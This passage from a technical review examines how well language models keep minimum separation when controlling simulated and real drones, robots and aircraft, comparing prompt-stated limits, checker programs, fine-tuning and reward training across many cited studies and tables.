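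As in the May version, the 5 m minimum is a strict condition in the problem statement, here called C2, but only a 100-point penalty in the score. In the July version, the language model sets a safety weight that multiplies this penalty. The example prompt suggests weights of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the last for safety, so a breach would deduct 70 points. With a safety weight of 0.05, it would deduct 5. The weights must add up to 1, but the formulas allow a safety weight of zero, which would remove the penalty. Ordinary code could rule this out by enforcing a minimum safety weight, although the drone could still trade separation for other goals.

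It is also unclear how quickly a new weight affects the drone's motion. Yan and colleagues write that the DDQN receives the weights, but they do not list them among its observations. If the weights enter only through the reward, they change what the DDQN learns over many steps but do not directly affect its next action.

The traffic description given to the model is also coarse. Software labels a neighbour "Safe" beyond 15 m, "Warning" from 5 to 15 m and "Critical" below 5 m. Because the minimum separation is 5 m, the "Critical" label appears only after separation has been lost. The example prompt includes a neighbour's distance of 7.2 m but not the 5 m minimum. Two drones flying head-on at 13 m/s each would go from 15 m apart to 5 m in about 0.4 seconds, so a neighbour could change from "Safe" to "Critical" between two of the model's replies, and only the DDQN could react in time.

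### Collision and handover figures

| Version | What the drone's language model sets | What acts 20 times a second | Collision rate given in the text | Handover rate given in the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Manoeuvre and station rule | No separate fast controller described | Below 0.08 for the two-model system | None |
| May 2026 | Target position and speed | Fixed program for the rotors, DDQN for the link | 0.07 with 30 drones | None |
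| July 2026 | Weights in the DDQN's score | DDQN for the rotors and the link | None | None |

The 2025 and 2026 rates are not directly comparable, because the team replaced the lane-based simulator with a three-dimensional one and used different models.

The abstract of the May 2026 paper reports a 23% reduction in physical collisions, but the text gives no collision rate for the baseline. If the reduction applies to the test with 30 drones, the rate fell from about 0.09 to 0.07, or about two percentage points, and most of the collisions remained.

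In a more informative comparison from the same paper, removing the stored examples and corrections from the drone's prompt raised the collision rate from 0.07 to 0.19. Qwen3.5-9B still had an instruction to fly safely in the fixed part of its prompt. If the baseline's rate was indeed about 0.09, this small model had roughly twice the collision rate of conventional software when it was given only its instructions and a description of the traffic. A stronger model might need fewer examples, but the team did not test one in the drone's role.

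Yan and colleagues also show three drones keeping the 5 m separation during a 20-second flight. Three drones have only three pairwise distances to maintain, compared with 435 for a fleet of 30. The flight shows that the system can work in light traffic, but it is too short to establish that the failure rate is low.

In July 2026, Yan and colleagues reported fewer collisions, but their evidence is a curve of episode length. Their system's episodes last nearly the maximum length, whereas the DDQN's often end early after severe collisions. "Nearly" suggests that some of their system's episodes also ended early, though they give no number in the text.

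The figures are clearer for the platform's capacity limit of 100 Mbps. The May 2026 system exceeded this limit in 0.0% of time steps with Qwen3.5-122B in charge, and in 84.5% without it, when the drones chose their links greedily. Some form of central control therefore helps, but this does not establish that a language model has to provide it. A short program could refuse any connection that would exceed capacity. In the paper's illustrations, the platform keeps up to five drones and offloads the rest, which means none out of four, two out of seven and five out of ten. Subtraction gives these numbers, although the model may still be useful for choosing which drones to move.

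The 0.0% figure also covers only the platform's total data rate. The four ground stations and the platform may each serve at most five drones, or 25 in total, but the problem statement requires every drone to have exactly one link. With 30 drones, no controller can meet both conditions, so at least five drones must have either no link or one that exceeds the limit.

Both 2026 papers plot the probability of a handover, and Yan and colleagues report that their system has the lowest probability at every traffic level. The text gives no values and the design has no cap, so this result shows that the system switches less than the baselines, but not whether it would stay within a particular handover limit.

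The scoring of handovers also changed. In May 2026, the platform's score lost 50 points for each step with excess load and 5 points for each handover. If data rates are ignored, a controller that maximised this score would make up to nine handovers to avoid one overloaded step. In July 2026, the platform's score had no handover penalty, and only the drones' own scores penalised switching.

The July prompt may also leave out most handovers. When a drone switches links, software deducts 5 from its data rate, then labels the result "Stable" at 20 Mbps or above, "Degraded" from 0 to 20 Mbps and "Hand-over" below zero. If the deduction is in Mbps, a drone with a 30 Mbps link would still have 25 Mbps, and its link would be labelled "Stable" in the prompt. Only a drone with less than 5 Mbps before the deduction would get the "Hand-over" label.

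## Controlled trials with the minimum distance written into the prompt

Yan and colleagues' example prompts leave out the minimum distance, so they cannot show whether a model would keep to one stated in the prompt. Li and Zhou test this more directly in the 2026 version of *LLM-Flock*. Their prompt states the limits as numbers, and they run the same task with and without a program that checks the model's replies.

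### The ten-robot circle

Ten simulated robots start at random places in a 100-by-100-unit square and have to form a circle around its centre. Each robot has its own language model and exchanges information with robots up to 15 units away. The prompt sets a minimum distance of 3 units between robots, a maximum move of 6 units per step, and a target of 10 units between neighbours. The units have no fixed size in metres.

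Each robot's model first proposes positions for the whole circle. A robot then drops its plan if a neighbour with more robots in range has a different one, so the group gradually settles on a single plan. After that, each model picks its robot's next position, step by step, based on the robot's own position and its neighbours' positions and goals.

Ten robots spaced 10 units apart form a circle with a radius of about 16 units, so the finished formation easily meets the 3-unit minimum. The robots could breach the minimum while moving into formation, because they cross each other's paths. Two robots moving towards each other can close the gap between them by 12 units in a single step, four times the minimum separation.

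The prompt also includes a priority rule. A robot's urgency is its distance from its goal, and the less urgent robot has to give way. The model must calculate and compare these distances itself.

### Collisions with the prompt alone

With only these instructions, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet each had collisions in 4 of 10 trials, and DeepSeek-R1 had them in 6. With the checking program, none of the three had any. Li and Zhou give the figures 4, 4 and 6 as numbers of collisions in their text, but as numbers of trials with collisions in the caption of their results table. They don't define a collision in the results, but their program treats any approach to within 3 units as a conflict, so the figures probably include losses of separation without contact.

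Ten trials per model are too few to rank the models, since four failures in ten are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 12% to 74%. Taken together, though, the trials are enough to show that the checker helped. If it had made no difference, the chance of all 14 failed trials being ones without it would be about 1 in 100,000. For GPT-5 alone, the chance would be about 1 in 23. The trials with the checker had no failures, but with only ten per model, they are weaker evidence of how rare failures are when it is used.

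The collisions could have happened even if the models were trying to keep the minimum distance, because all ten choose their moves at the same time and none knows where its neighbours will go next. Suppose two robots are 8 units apart and each moves 4 units towards the other. Each has picked a spot 4 units from the other's current position, which looks safe, but they meet in the middle. A very cautious model could have prevented this by staying at least 9 units from every neighbour's current position, which allows for the neighbour's largest possible move. The instruction in the prompt did not keep the robots apart, but the results reflect how well the models anticipate each other as well as how well they follow the instruction.

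### How the checker works

The program runs at every step, before any robot moves:

1. It collects the next position that each model proposes. A robot whose model gives an invalid reply stays where it is.
2. It tests each robot against those within communication range. Two robots are in conflict if their proposed positions are 3 units apart or less, or if their straight paths come that close. Testing the paths catches robots that swap places, whose final positions may be far enough apart.
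3. In each conflict, the robot with the lower urgency gets a new prompt. This states the rejected path, the required distance, the smallest predicted distance and the other robot's path, and asks for a new position. The program then tests everything again, for up to three rounds.
4. If a conflict still remains, the robot with the lower urgency holds its position for that step.

Testing only robots in range is enough if every robot obeys the speed limit. Two robots more than 15 units apart can each move at most 6 units in a step, so they stay more than 3 units apart. If one of them moved 8 units, they could end up closer than that. Li and Zhou do not say whether their program rejects such a move, and they give no results for the speed limit.

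The last step also has a gap, because the program does not test again after telling a robot to hold. Suppose robot A is at (0, 0) and robot B, which has priority, is flying from (4, 0) to (−2, 0). If A holds, B's path passes through A's position. Re-prompting A may not help, because every path it could take starts on B's path. A hold can also create a new conflict with a third robot that was about to move into the position A had planned to leave.

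None of this caused a breach in the 30 trials, where the robots were never less than 3 units apart. The program could also easily close the gap by testing again after each hold and stopping more robots until no conflict is left. In the worst case all ten would stay put, which is safe if they were far enough apart at the start of the step. Each step would then begin and end safely, whatever the models replied. This assumes that the robots follow their planned paths and know their positions exactly, which real drones don't. Li and Zhou state that their method gives no formal guarantee and suggest adding a lower-level safety filter.

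### Blocking an action or explaining the rule

The checker shows a robot where its neighbour is going, lets the model try again, and can override the model's answer. Li and Zhou don't report how many conflicts the new prompts resolved and how many ended in a hold. But a model can repeat an unsafe answer three times, so the prompts alone cannot ensure separation. They probably help mainly by letting the robots keep making progress, since a group that resolved every conflict by holding could get stuck.

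Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MetaAct*, separated these effects in text-based simulations of science experiments and online shopping. In the science tasks, for example, the model must select the thermometer before the object it is measuring, since the wrong order can end the task at once. They gave DeepSeek-V4-flash the same rules either as text in the prompt or as code that rejects forbidden actions. With the text, the model broke a rule in 70% of the science tasks, the same as without the rules, and in 39% of the shopping tasks, compared with 40% without them. With the code, the rates fell to 0% and 1%.

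The near-zero rates are unsurprising, because the code that blocked the actions also counted the violations. The text had no effect even though its rules were correct, which is more informative. In a further test with GPT-4.1-mini, blocking removed the violations, and combining it with a message that explained the rule improved task performance the most. If LLM-Flock works the same way, the hold keeps the robots safe and the new prompt helps them reach their goals.

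Blocking can also interfere with successful attempts. Zhao and colleagues had a model derive an early version of the shopping code only from failed attempts, and that version interfered with 61% of the successful ones.

Holding still is a good last resort in LLM-Flock because the robots move in separate steps and are already stationary when they hold. A drone flying at 20 m/s and braking at 4 m/s² needs 50 m to stop. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in the air. It could circle instead, but at 20 m/s and a 30° bank the circle is about 140 m wide, and all of that space would have to be free. A fallback for such aircraft has to plan an escape path early.

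Li and Zhou also flew three to five palm-sized Crazyflie drones in a room with motion-capture cameras. With GPT-5, the drones formed a triangle, a square, a cross and a circle. The flights show that small drones can fly the planned formations. They did not include GPT-5's real response times, so they do not show what would happen if the drones kept moving while waiting for an answer.

### Earlier failures in flocking and path finding

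LLM-Flock builds on an earlier, failed attempt by the same laboratory. In *Challenges Faced by Large Language Models in Solving Multi-Agent Flocking*, Li, Menon and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a similar prompt, including a minimum distance and a top speed, but no checker and no shared plan. In nearly 60% of tests where five robots had to form a circle, they gathered at a single point. The model treated a circle as a place equally far from all the other robots, which is the circle's centre.

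The team then simplified the task so that only one robot moved, and it had to stay 10 units from a stationary one. It drifted away. At one point the moving robot was at x = −16.96 and the other at x = 17.04, 34 units apart, and the model misidentified which side the other robot was on. The team suspects that the model overlooked the minus sign. GPT-4-Turbo did no better in practice. About 80% of its tests failed, mostly because its answers didn't follow the required format.

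In *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Models has not Succeeded*, Chen, Koenig and Dilkina (2024) had GPT-4-Turbo move several agents across a grid where no two could enter the same cell. A simple program checked each step and told the model about any conflict, so this trial too tested the model together with a checker. On an empty 8-by-8 grid, the model succeeded every time with up to eight agents and 60% of the time with 16. On a larger map with rooms, success fell from 100% with two agents to 80% with four and 20% with eight. In a maze, the model failed even with two agents. Each figure comes from only five scenarios.

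Because the program caught the conflicts, most failures were of other kinds. In 77% of these failures the agents went back and forth in one area, and in the rest they took very long detours. But the model often needed correction. In successful runs with eight agents on the room map, it averaged 2.4 attempts per step.

Chen and colleagues also found that GPT-4-Turbo never broke the rule that an agent may only move to a neighbouring cell, though the prompt barely mentioned it. Yet the model could not reliably detect whether two agents in a list had the same coordinates, so it had much more trouble with a limit on pairs of agents than with one on single agents. They attributed its failures to weak reasoning, a poor understanding of where obstacles were, and a limited context length, which forced restarts that erased its record of where the agents had been.

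Newer models have overcome much of this. With GPT-5, LLM-Flock's robots consistently reached the target formation with no remaining shape error. *The Collaboration Gap*, a 2025 study of cooperation between models, found that GPT-5 solved mazes of up to 12 by 12 cells perfectly. Those mazes were smaller than the 32-by-32 maze that GPT-4-Turbo failed to solve, and the task included no separation limit.

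However, better reasoning did not remove the need for coordination. When Li and Zhou turned off plan sharing, three robots using GPT-5 failed to form even a triangle because each followed its own plan.

### Newer tests in which the model's actions have consequences

*Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (Khatana, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent closed-loop test, in which the model's actions change the situation it faces next. Two simulated vehicles had to visit several places on a shared road network, and a trial failed if they ever came within the stated separation of 7 m. A separate program predicted both routes and reported the place and time of any conflict to the affected vehicle's language model, which then replanned while the other vehicle kept its route.

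Avoiding collisions became harder as the number of places rose from two to nine. Khatana and colleagues report planning times and route lengths, but they report no comparison without the checking program and do not name the language model. They tested two drones together only in simulation and flew one real drone. The study is therefore a second example of the checker design, but it gives no evidence that a newer model keeps a minimum distance because the prompt specifies it.

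The best evidence on current models comes from *IndustryNav* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), which tests them in a simulated warehouse with moving workers and forklifts. Its revised version includes models from 2026. Each model steers one robot using a camera image, the robot's position and its last few steps. The robot can turn, stop or move about 1.5 m forward. The study counts a collision whenever the robot covers less than 95% of the distance it was told to move.

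| Controller | Runs that reached the goal | Forward moves counted as collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59% | 4.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 21% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20% | 46.6% |
| Conventional planner with a full map | 100% | 5.6% |

The three best models on this measure had slightly fewer collisions per move than the conventional planner, a respectable result given that the planner had the whole map and the models had only a camera view. But this still falls far short of a hard limit, since at 4.8% a robot would have about two collisions in 40 forward moves. The test used a single robot and measured contact and close approaches rather than compliance with a stated minimum distance. No one appears to have repeated Li and Zhou's comparison using models as strong as GPT-6 Astra.

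### Written tests of safety knowledge

Written tests are much cheaper and can cover far more situations. *UAVBench* (Ferrag, Lakas and Debbah, 2025) tested 32 models, including GPT-5, on 50,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions. The models did well on perception and on rules and policy. They had more trouble with energy management, ethical decisions and, most important for separation, coordinating several drones.

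In *Defining and Evaluating Physical Safety for Large Language Models*, Tang, Chen and Ho (2024) gave older models more than 400 instructions for controlling a drone, many of them dangerous or illegal, and ran the code the models wrote in a flight simulator. GPT-3.5-Turbo avoided a collision in 14% of the risky cases. When the prompt included a few examples of safe behaviour, that figure rose to 95%, and Gemini Pro's rose from 33% to 92%.

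In-context learning can therefore change behaviour a great deal, unlike the rules in MetaAct, which had no effect. But a model also gets a good collision score if it refuses or writes code that does not run. CodeLlama-7B scored 99%, although it was weak at writing working code. An LLM controlling a drone in mid-flight cannot rely on refusing or failing to act, because doing nothing can also end in a collision. The examples helped less when the danger was not obvious, as in a request to take off, fly above a car and land.

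Google DeepMind's ASIMOV-2.0 tests numerical limits more directly. In an example from *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), the instructions allow a robot to lift up to 10 kg with one arm, require both arms for anything between 10 and 20 kg, and forbid heavier objects. The model has to point to the items it may lift. According to *ARC* (2026), a paper on robot governance, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all violated at least 30% of the constraints when they had to combine such limits with physics and images. *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (2025), which introduced the test, reports better compliance after additional training in reasoning.

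### Several limits at once

A vehicle's prompt usually contains several limits, and keeping all of them is harder than keeping each one. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, measured this with writing tasks that a program can score, such as avoiding a certain letter or writing exactly three paragraphs. Across 15 models, the average chance of meeting any one of k constraints was close to

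72% × 0.922^(k−1).

With eight constraints that is about 41%, but the models met all eight only 5.7% of the time. GPT-5.5 did best, but it met all the constraints less than half the time once there were seven. Giving a model five attempts helped only as much as removing one or two constraints.

The reason for this decline may also apply to flying, although the rates themselves do not, since checking a distance is a different task from counting sentences. Vasileva found that failures on different constraints were nearly independent, so the chances of meeting each one multiply. A minimum distance is one sentence in the prompt, but with ten drones it applies to 45 pairs. If a model judged each pair correctly 99% of the time, independently, it would get all 45 right only 64% of the time. The real figure should be higher, because most pairs are far apart and easy to judge.

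A limit's position in the prompt and the number of other instructions can also affect how reliably a model follows it. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) reports that most models followed constraints at the start of a list more reliably, while Claude and Gemini models did better with later ones. Nearly all models got worse with more than 15 constraints. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) describes an earlier study in which, as instructions increased from 10 to 500, the strongest models' performance stayed steady at first and then fell more sharply. An operator who adds a few harmless instructions could therefore make a model less likely to follow a safety limit, even without changing the limit's wording.

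### Why a correct answer is weaker evidence

A model can restate a limit correctly and still break it. *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) tested seven models by asking them to write research proposals within fixed constraints, then to make the proposals more novel and ambitious over several turns. When asked, the models could restate the constraints almost perfectly. Yet with Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share of proposals that departed from a constraint the model had just restated ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 93% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42% to 99%. Claude Opus 4.6 rated most of these constraints as stretched rather than clearly broken. With a minimum separation, any shortfall is a breach, so 2.9 units breaks a 3-unit limit.

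Written questions also present situations that someone else has chosen, whereas in a closed loop a model's earlier choices determine what it faces. If it waits too long to brake, it may reach a point from which no permitted action keeps the minimum distance. A model with this weakness could still answer every question about well-spaced traffic correctly. Conversely, a written test counts errors that a controller would soon correct.

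The information the model receives may also be wrong. In a real-robot trial in *Embodied Agents Take Control* (2026), the software reported how far the robot had been ordered to move, not how far it had moved. The model also had no direct way to detect when the robot's true heading drifted from the one it assumed. With such errors, a model could correctly calculate from the positions it had that two vehicles were 4 m apart and still breach a 3 m limit because one position was off by 2 m.

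## Air traffic simulations with general and specially trained models

Training a model on the task might work better than putting instructions in its prompt. Sharifi and colleagues retrained Qwen-Math-7B, a small open mathematics model, and tested it on drone delivery routes over Frisco, Texas, in BlueSky, an open-source air traffic simulator. The model controls only a drone's speed, so it has to keep drones apart where routes merge or cross by making one arrive before the other.

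### Training data from hand-written rules

Delivery companies rarely publish detailed flight data, so the team wrote a set of rules, let the rules fly the simulated drones, and recorded each decision. The rules depend on how close a drone is to its next waypoint, which may be a merge or a crossing:

- Far from the waypoint, a drone slows down if another is within a safety distance ahead and speeds up if one is close behind. Otherwise it accelerates until it reaches its desired speed.
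- Near the waypoint, it slows down for a drone ahead on any route and accelerates if there is none.
- If two drones near the waypoint are already dangerously close, the faster one accelerates and the slower one decelerates. If their speeds are equal, the program chooses an action for one at random and gives the other the opposite action.

The simulator produced more than 38,000 decisions in under ten minutes. Software then described each situation in text and added verbal labels to the numbers, such as "very safe" for a distance of 1,549 m. The published example prompt includes instructions to avoid collisions and not to slow down unnecessarily, but it gives no minimum distance, so the model has to infer the limit from the decisions it is trained on.

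The model cannot learn everything the rules do this way. Its prompt describes only the drones ahead, so when the rules sped up a drone because another was close behind, the prompt omits the reason. The rule for equal speeds works because one program assigns both drones' actions. When two drones query the model separately, nothing coordinates their actions, and both may accelerate.

### Two training methods

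The team trained one version of the model with supervised fine-tuning and another with a reward. Both methods train a small set of added weights and leave the original weights unchanged.

Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the added weights to make the rules' answer to each prompt more probable. This training took about six hours.

The reward-based method, group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model answer each prompt several times, in this case four. A formula scores the answers, and training makes the above-average ones more likely and the below-average ones less likely. The size of the adjustment for answer k depends on

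A_k = R_k − (R_1 + R_2 + R_3 + R_4)/4,

where R_k is the answer's score. Suppose a correct action scores 0.5 and a wrong one −0.5. If one answer in four is correct, its A is 0.75 and each of the others has −0.25. If all four are wrong, every A is zero, and these scores teach the model nothing about the right action. GRPO took about 14 hours. The team's hardware limited it to four answers per prompt, so its results are weak evidence about what the method could achieve with more.

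Sharifi and colleagues describe the reward as favouring separation and right of way, but their formula only compares the model's answer with the rules' answer. One part checks the action, and the other measures how similar the two texts are, letter by letter. "Accelerate" and "Decelerate" differ in only two letters, so if the correct answer is to decelerate, a correctly formatted reply that recommends accelerating is about 95% similar to it, while one that recommends holding speed is only about 76% similar. The action check penalises both mistakes equally, so accelerating, the more dangerous mistake, gets the higher total score.

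Neither method rewards the model for actually keeping drones apart. Both train it to copy the rules.

### Agreement with the rules

The original model agreed with the rules in 27% of the situations held back from training, less than the 33% expected from picking one of the three actions at random. Formatting may be part of the reason, since replies stopped after ten tokens and the original model may often not have named an action by then. GRPO raised agreement to 53%, well below the 88% reached with supervised fine-tuning.

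These percentages do not show how serious the mistakes were. Holding speed when the rules call for accelerating usually causes a small delay, whereas accelerating when they call for decelerating can cause a near mid-air collision (NMAC). The team also reports precision (the share of a model's choices of an action that were right) and recall (the share of cases calling for an action in which the model chose it). But precision is 75% for all three versions, and recall is always three quarters of the accuracy. The scoring program would produce this pattern if it put every wrong answer into a single fourth category, and precision and recall would then not show which mistakes the model made.

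### Results in simulated traffic

The team then had the model control ten of the 25 to 30 drones in each simulated episode, while the rules controlled the rest. The drones flew on five or six routes. The team ran ten episodes with each version of the model in each of three route layouts, A, B and C. They do not state what distance counts as an NMAC.

| Layout | Version of Qwen-Math-7B | NMACs per episode | Between two model-flown drones | Between a model-flown and a rule-based drone | Model-flown drones that finished without an NMAC |
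|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Original | 3.5 | 2.7 | 0.8 | 12% |
| A | Supervised | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 77% |
| A | GRPO | 1.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 57% |
| B | Original | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 20% |
| B | Supervised | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 62% |
| B | GRPO | 3.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 27% |
| C | Original | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5% |
| C | Supervised | 1.9 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 52% |
| C | GRPO | 2.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 42% |

Supervised fine-tuning reduced NMACs by between 44% and 71%, and the differences are too large to be due to chance, even with only ten episodes each. But the fine-tuned models still had one or two NMACs per episode, which is very poor for a limit that should never be broken.

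NMACs do not explain all of the failures. In layout C, the supervised model's NMACs involved at most 2.7 of its ten drones per episode on average. This counts two drones for each of the 0.8 encounters between model-flown drones and one for each of the 1.1 other encounters. But only 5.2 drones finished without an NMAC, so 4.8 failed. About two drones per episode must therefore have failed for another reason, perhaps because they did not reach their destination in time.

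NMACs also seem to have been especially likely between two model-flown drones. Ten model-flown drones form 45 pairs with each other and 150 to 200 pairs with rule-based drones. If all pairs met equally often, two drones flown by the supervised model would have been at least twice as likely to have an NMAC as a mixed pair. The loss of the rule that assigns opposite actions may have contributed.

Alongside rule-based drones, GRPO did worse than supervised fine-tuning in every layout. In layouts B and C, it had as many NMACs with these drones as the original model did, or slightly more. That comparison is somewhat unfair to GRPO, because the original model's drones often had an NMAC early and so had less time to meet others. GRPO had the fewest NMACs between model-flown drones in layout C, which Sharifi and colleagues take as a sign of better coordination, but the difference between 0.6 and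 0.8 is well within the variation between episodes.

### Why 88% agreement leaves frequent NMACs

The supervised model's successful flights lasted 5.7 to 8.1 minutes on average. In a related study from the same laboratory, models made a decision every three seconds. If the supervised model did too, an average successful flight would contain about 114 to 162 decisions. At 88% agreement with the rules, about 14 to 19 of those decisions would differ from them.

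The errors may also be concentrated where they do the most harm. Drones spend much of a flight far from other drones, when the right action is easy to find. If 80% of the test situations were of this kind and the model got all of them right, it could score 88% overall while getting only 40% of the difficult situations right.

The tests are also limited because their situations came from flights controlled by the rules. When the model controls the drones, its mistakes can bring them closer together or leave them moving faster than the rules would have allowed. Such situations were rare in its training data, so it is more likely to make another mistake. This difference between the conditions in training and in use is called distribution shift. The drones' weak acceleration also makes recovery slow. If the weaker type accelerates for three seconds when it should have decelerated, it ends up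 about 6 m/s too fast and needs another six seconds of braking to lose that speed.

### The missing score for the rules

The rules that the model copies may themselves cause some of the NMACs. Sharifi and colleagues call the rules a policy that enforces safe separation, but they did not run the three layouts with the rules controlling every drone. If that test produced no NMACs, the model's copying errors would be the cause, and more accurate copying should help. But if the rules led to as many NMACs as the model did, a perfect copy would be no safer, and the team would need better rules or a different training goal.

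The nearest substitute is *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems* by Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026). They simulated 20 drones of the same two types over the same suburb, with the same three actions, and counted any approach within 100 m as an NMAC. They compared a similar set of rules with a small neural network that learned by trial and error in the simulator and does not process language. The table shows their results for a fleet of ten stronger drones sharing the airspace with ten weaker ones.

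| Stronger fleet | Weaker fleet | NMACs per episode | Drones that finished without an NMAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | Random actions | 7.99 | 20% |
| Rules | Rules | 0.77 | 93% |
| Learned network | Learned network | 0.22 | 98% |
| Learned network | Rules | 0.006 | 99.9% |

Of the rule-based drones, 93% finished without an NMAC, compared with 52% to 77% of those flown by the supervised language model. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different routes and traffic. If the rules do about as well in layouts A, B and C, most of the model's NMACs come from copying the rules imperfectly. An operator would then be safer using the rules themselves, which are a short piece of ordinary code and need no graphics card.

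The GRPO-trained model had trouble with rule-based drones, but the last row of the table shows that the learned network did best when it shared the airspace with them, so mixed traffic is not harder in itself. The network had practised with rule-based drones in the simulator, with a penalty for every NMAC, whereas GRPO scored the model only on written answers. However, the network's safety came with longer flights. When it flew both fleets, flights averaged about 7.2 minutes for the stronger drones and 8.9 for the weaker ones, compared with 5.9 and 7.1 under the rules.

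### Training on what happens in the simulator

A language model can also learn from the consequences of its actions. Xue, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Naturalistic Human-Machine Teaming with LLM Agents*, trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to steer one aircraft past five others to a waypoint. A separate program detected conflicts and called the model only when it found one. The model then chose whether to fly straight on or turn 22.5° or 45° to either side. It lost up to one point of reward when the aircraft came too close to another, and smaller amounts for detours and sharp turns.

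Training raised GPT-2's success rate over 1,000 test episodes from 65.9% to 94.8%. It raised the success rate of a conventional neural network with about 12,000 trainable parameters from 64.3% to 96.1%. (The paper's abstract gives a rise from 65.9% to 96.1%, which combines GPT-2's starting rate with the other network's final rate.) After training, GPT-2 failed 52 times and the conventional network 39 times, a difference that could be due to chance. But GPT-2 needed more than seven million trainable parameters, made more unnecessary turns, and got worse when training continued beyond 20,000 episodes.

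Learning from outcomes therefore worked much better here than GRPO did for Qwen-Math-7B, although the task was easier. The untrained GPT-2 already succeeded in two thirds of the episodes, and the model controlled only one aircraft. A better test would be to train the same language model on the same traffic with both methods.

Such training does not guarantee a minimum distance, whatever kind of network is trained. In *Decentralized Coordination of Autonomous Traffic Through Advanced Air Mobility Corridors*, Aloor and Balakrishnan (2026) trained a network that does not use language to fly small fixed-wing aircraft through air corridors, with a penalty for coming within 300 m of another aircraft. With three aircraft, the number used in training, they were closer than this for 1% to 2% of their time in the corridors. With ten, this rose to between 12% and 17%. No aircraft collided, but Aloor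 and Balakrishnan expect a separate system to intervene whenever two come within the minimum distance.

### General models with tools and more time

A general model without special training can do much better than Qwen-Math-7B did if software gives it the relevant calculations and it has minutes to act. In *Automatic Control With Human-Like Reasoning* (Andriuskevicius, 2024), GPT-4o and Llama3-70B acted as air traffic controllers for airliners in the BlueSky simulator. The models could request every aircraft's position, a list of predicted conflicts with the time and distance of closest approach, and an update after a chosen interval. They could order aircraft to change heading or altitude. Each of the 120 test conflicts involved two to four aircraft that would have collided without intervention.

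In some runs, the model also had an experience library, a database of earlier conflicts with notes on which commands had helped. In others, three agents running the same model divided the work, with one planning, one sending the commands and one checking the result.

| Set-up | Conflicts resolved by GPT-4o | Conflicts resolved by Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 112 of 120 | 62 of 120 |
| One agent with experience library | 119 of 120 | 91 of 120 |
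| Three agents | 116 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Three agents with experience library | 116 of 120 | 115 of 120 |

These are good results for models from 2024, but the best one may be too favourable. The library held 110 reports out of a possible 120, which suggests that they came from the same 120 conflicts used in the test. The model may therefore have retrieved a solution to the same conflict it was being tested on. Even if it did not, one failure in 120 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%.

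Some failures were simple mistakes in comparing numbers. Llama3-70B generated a plan that put two aircraft 500 feet apart vertically and described this as more than the required 2,000 feet. The checking agent then reported that no conflict remained, although the tool's output still listed one. GPT-4o sometimes sent two aircraft to the same altitude, or made a new plan before the first had time to work.

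Andriuskevicius improved the prompts and reran the unresolved conflicts for every set-up except the single Llama3-70B agents. The single GPT-4o agent then resolved all of its remaining conflicts, both with and without the library. The three GPT-4o agents with the library resolved two of the four conflicts they had previously failed to resolve. He did not rerun the conflicts that the models had already resolved. The models' answers vary from run to run, so some of those successes might have turned into failures.

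The models also had far more time to act than a drone would. In a published example with three aircraft, the first conflict report came 218 seconds before the closest approach. By the time the model had turned one aircraft and asked for a new report, 163 seconds remained. In those 55 seconds, two drones flying head-on at 20 m/s each would get 2.2 km closer to each other.

### Planning a schedule and reacting in time

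Models do best when they can plan all the traffic in advance. In *AirTrafficGen*, Gould, De Ath and colleagues (2025) asked 14 models to write practice scenarios for air traffic controllers. The airspace was a network of points 20 nautical miles (37 km) apart. The model chose each aircraft's route, starting time and one of two speeds, and had to ensure that no two aircraft were at the same point at the same time or swapped points in one step.

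With 30 aircraft on seven routes, random schedules contained 28.4 interacting pairs on average. GPT-5 produced ten schedules for each number of aircraft tested up to 30, and none contained an interacting pair. OpenAI's o3 and gpt-oss-120b also had none with 30 aircraft, though both occasionally had some with fewer aircraft. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 0.9 pairs, the small Qwen3-8B 12.2 and GPT-4.1 16.0. The small gpt-oss-20b, which reasons at length before answering, averaged 0.2 pairs, compared with 11.0 for the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, which does not reason this way, so size alone does not explain the differences.

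Several features make this task easier than controlling moving drones. The model chooses where and when every aircraft starts, so it can avoid difficult situations instead of having to resolve them. The aircraft follow the schedule exactly. The prompt also instructs the model to trace their paths and correct any interactions before answering, and allows 35,000 tokens or more for this. At 100 tokens per second, a 35,000-token reply would take almost six minutes.

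A program can also check a finished schedule and return it to the model for revision. In a follow-up described in *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026), GPT-5 met the required accuracy on every measure with this feedback and came close without it. A drone in flight can't undo a bad manoeuvre in this way.

Planning can still be useful after take-off if the controller keeps updating its plan. Mallard, a planning system described in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026), continuously simulates where all aircraft are heading. It resolves the earliest predicted conflict first, then simulates everything again in case the solution created another. It also checks whether aircraft would stay apart if radio contact failed. Simulating a command before sending it would catch errors like GPT-4o's, which sent two aircraft to the same altitude.

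A flight without a loss of separation may still have been unsafe, so it matters to check what could have gone wrong. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), assessors of trainee controllers graded two AI agents by the standards they apply to people. No exercise had a loss of separation, but most of the agents' grades were unsatisfactory. One assessment listed an unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation, even though the aircraft stayed far enough apart throughout.

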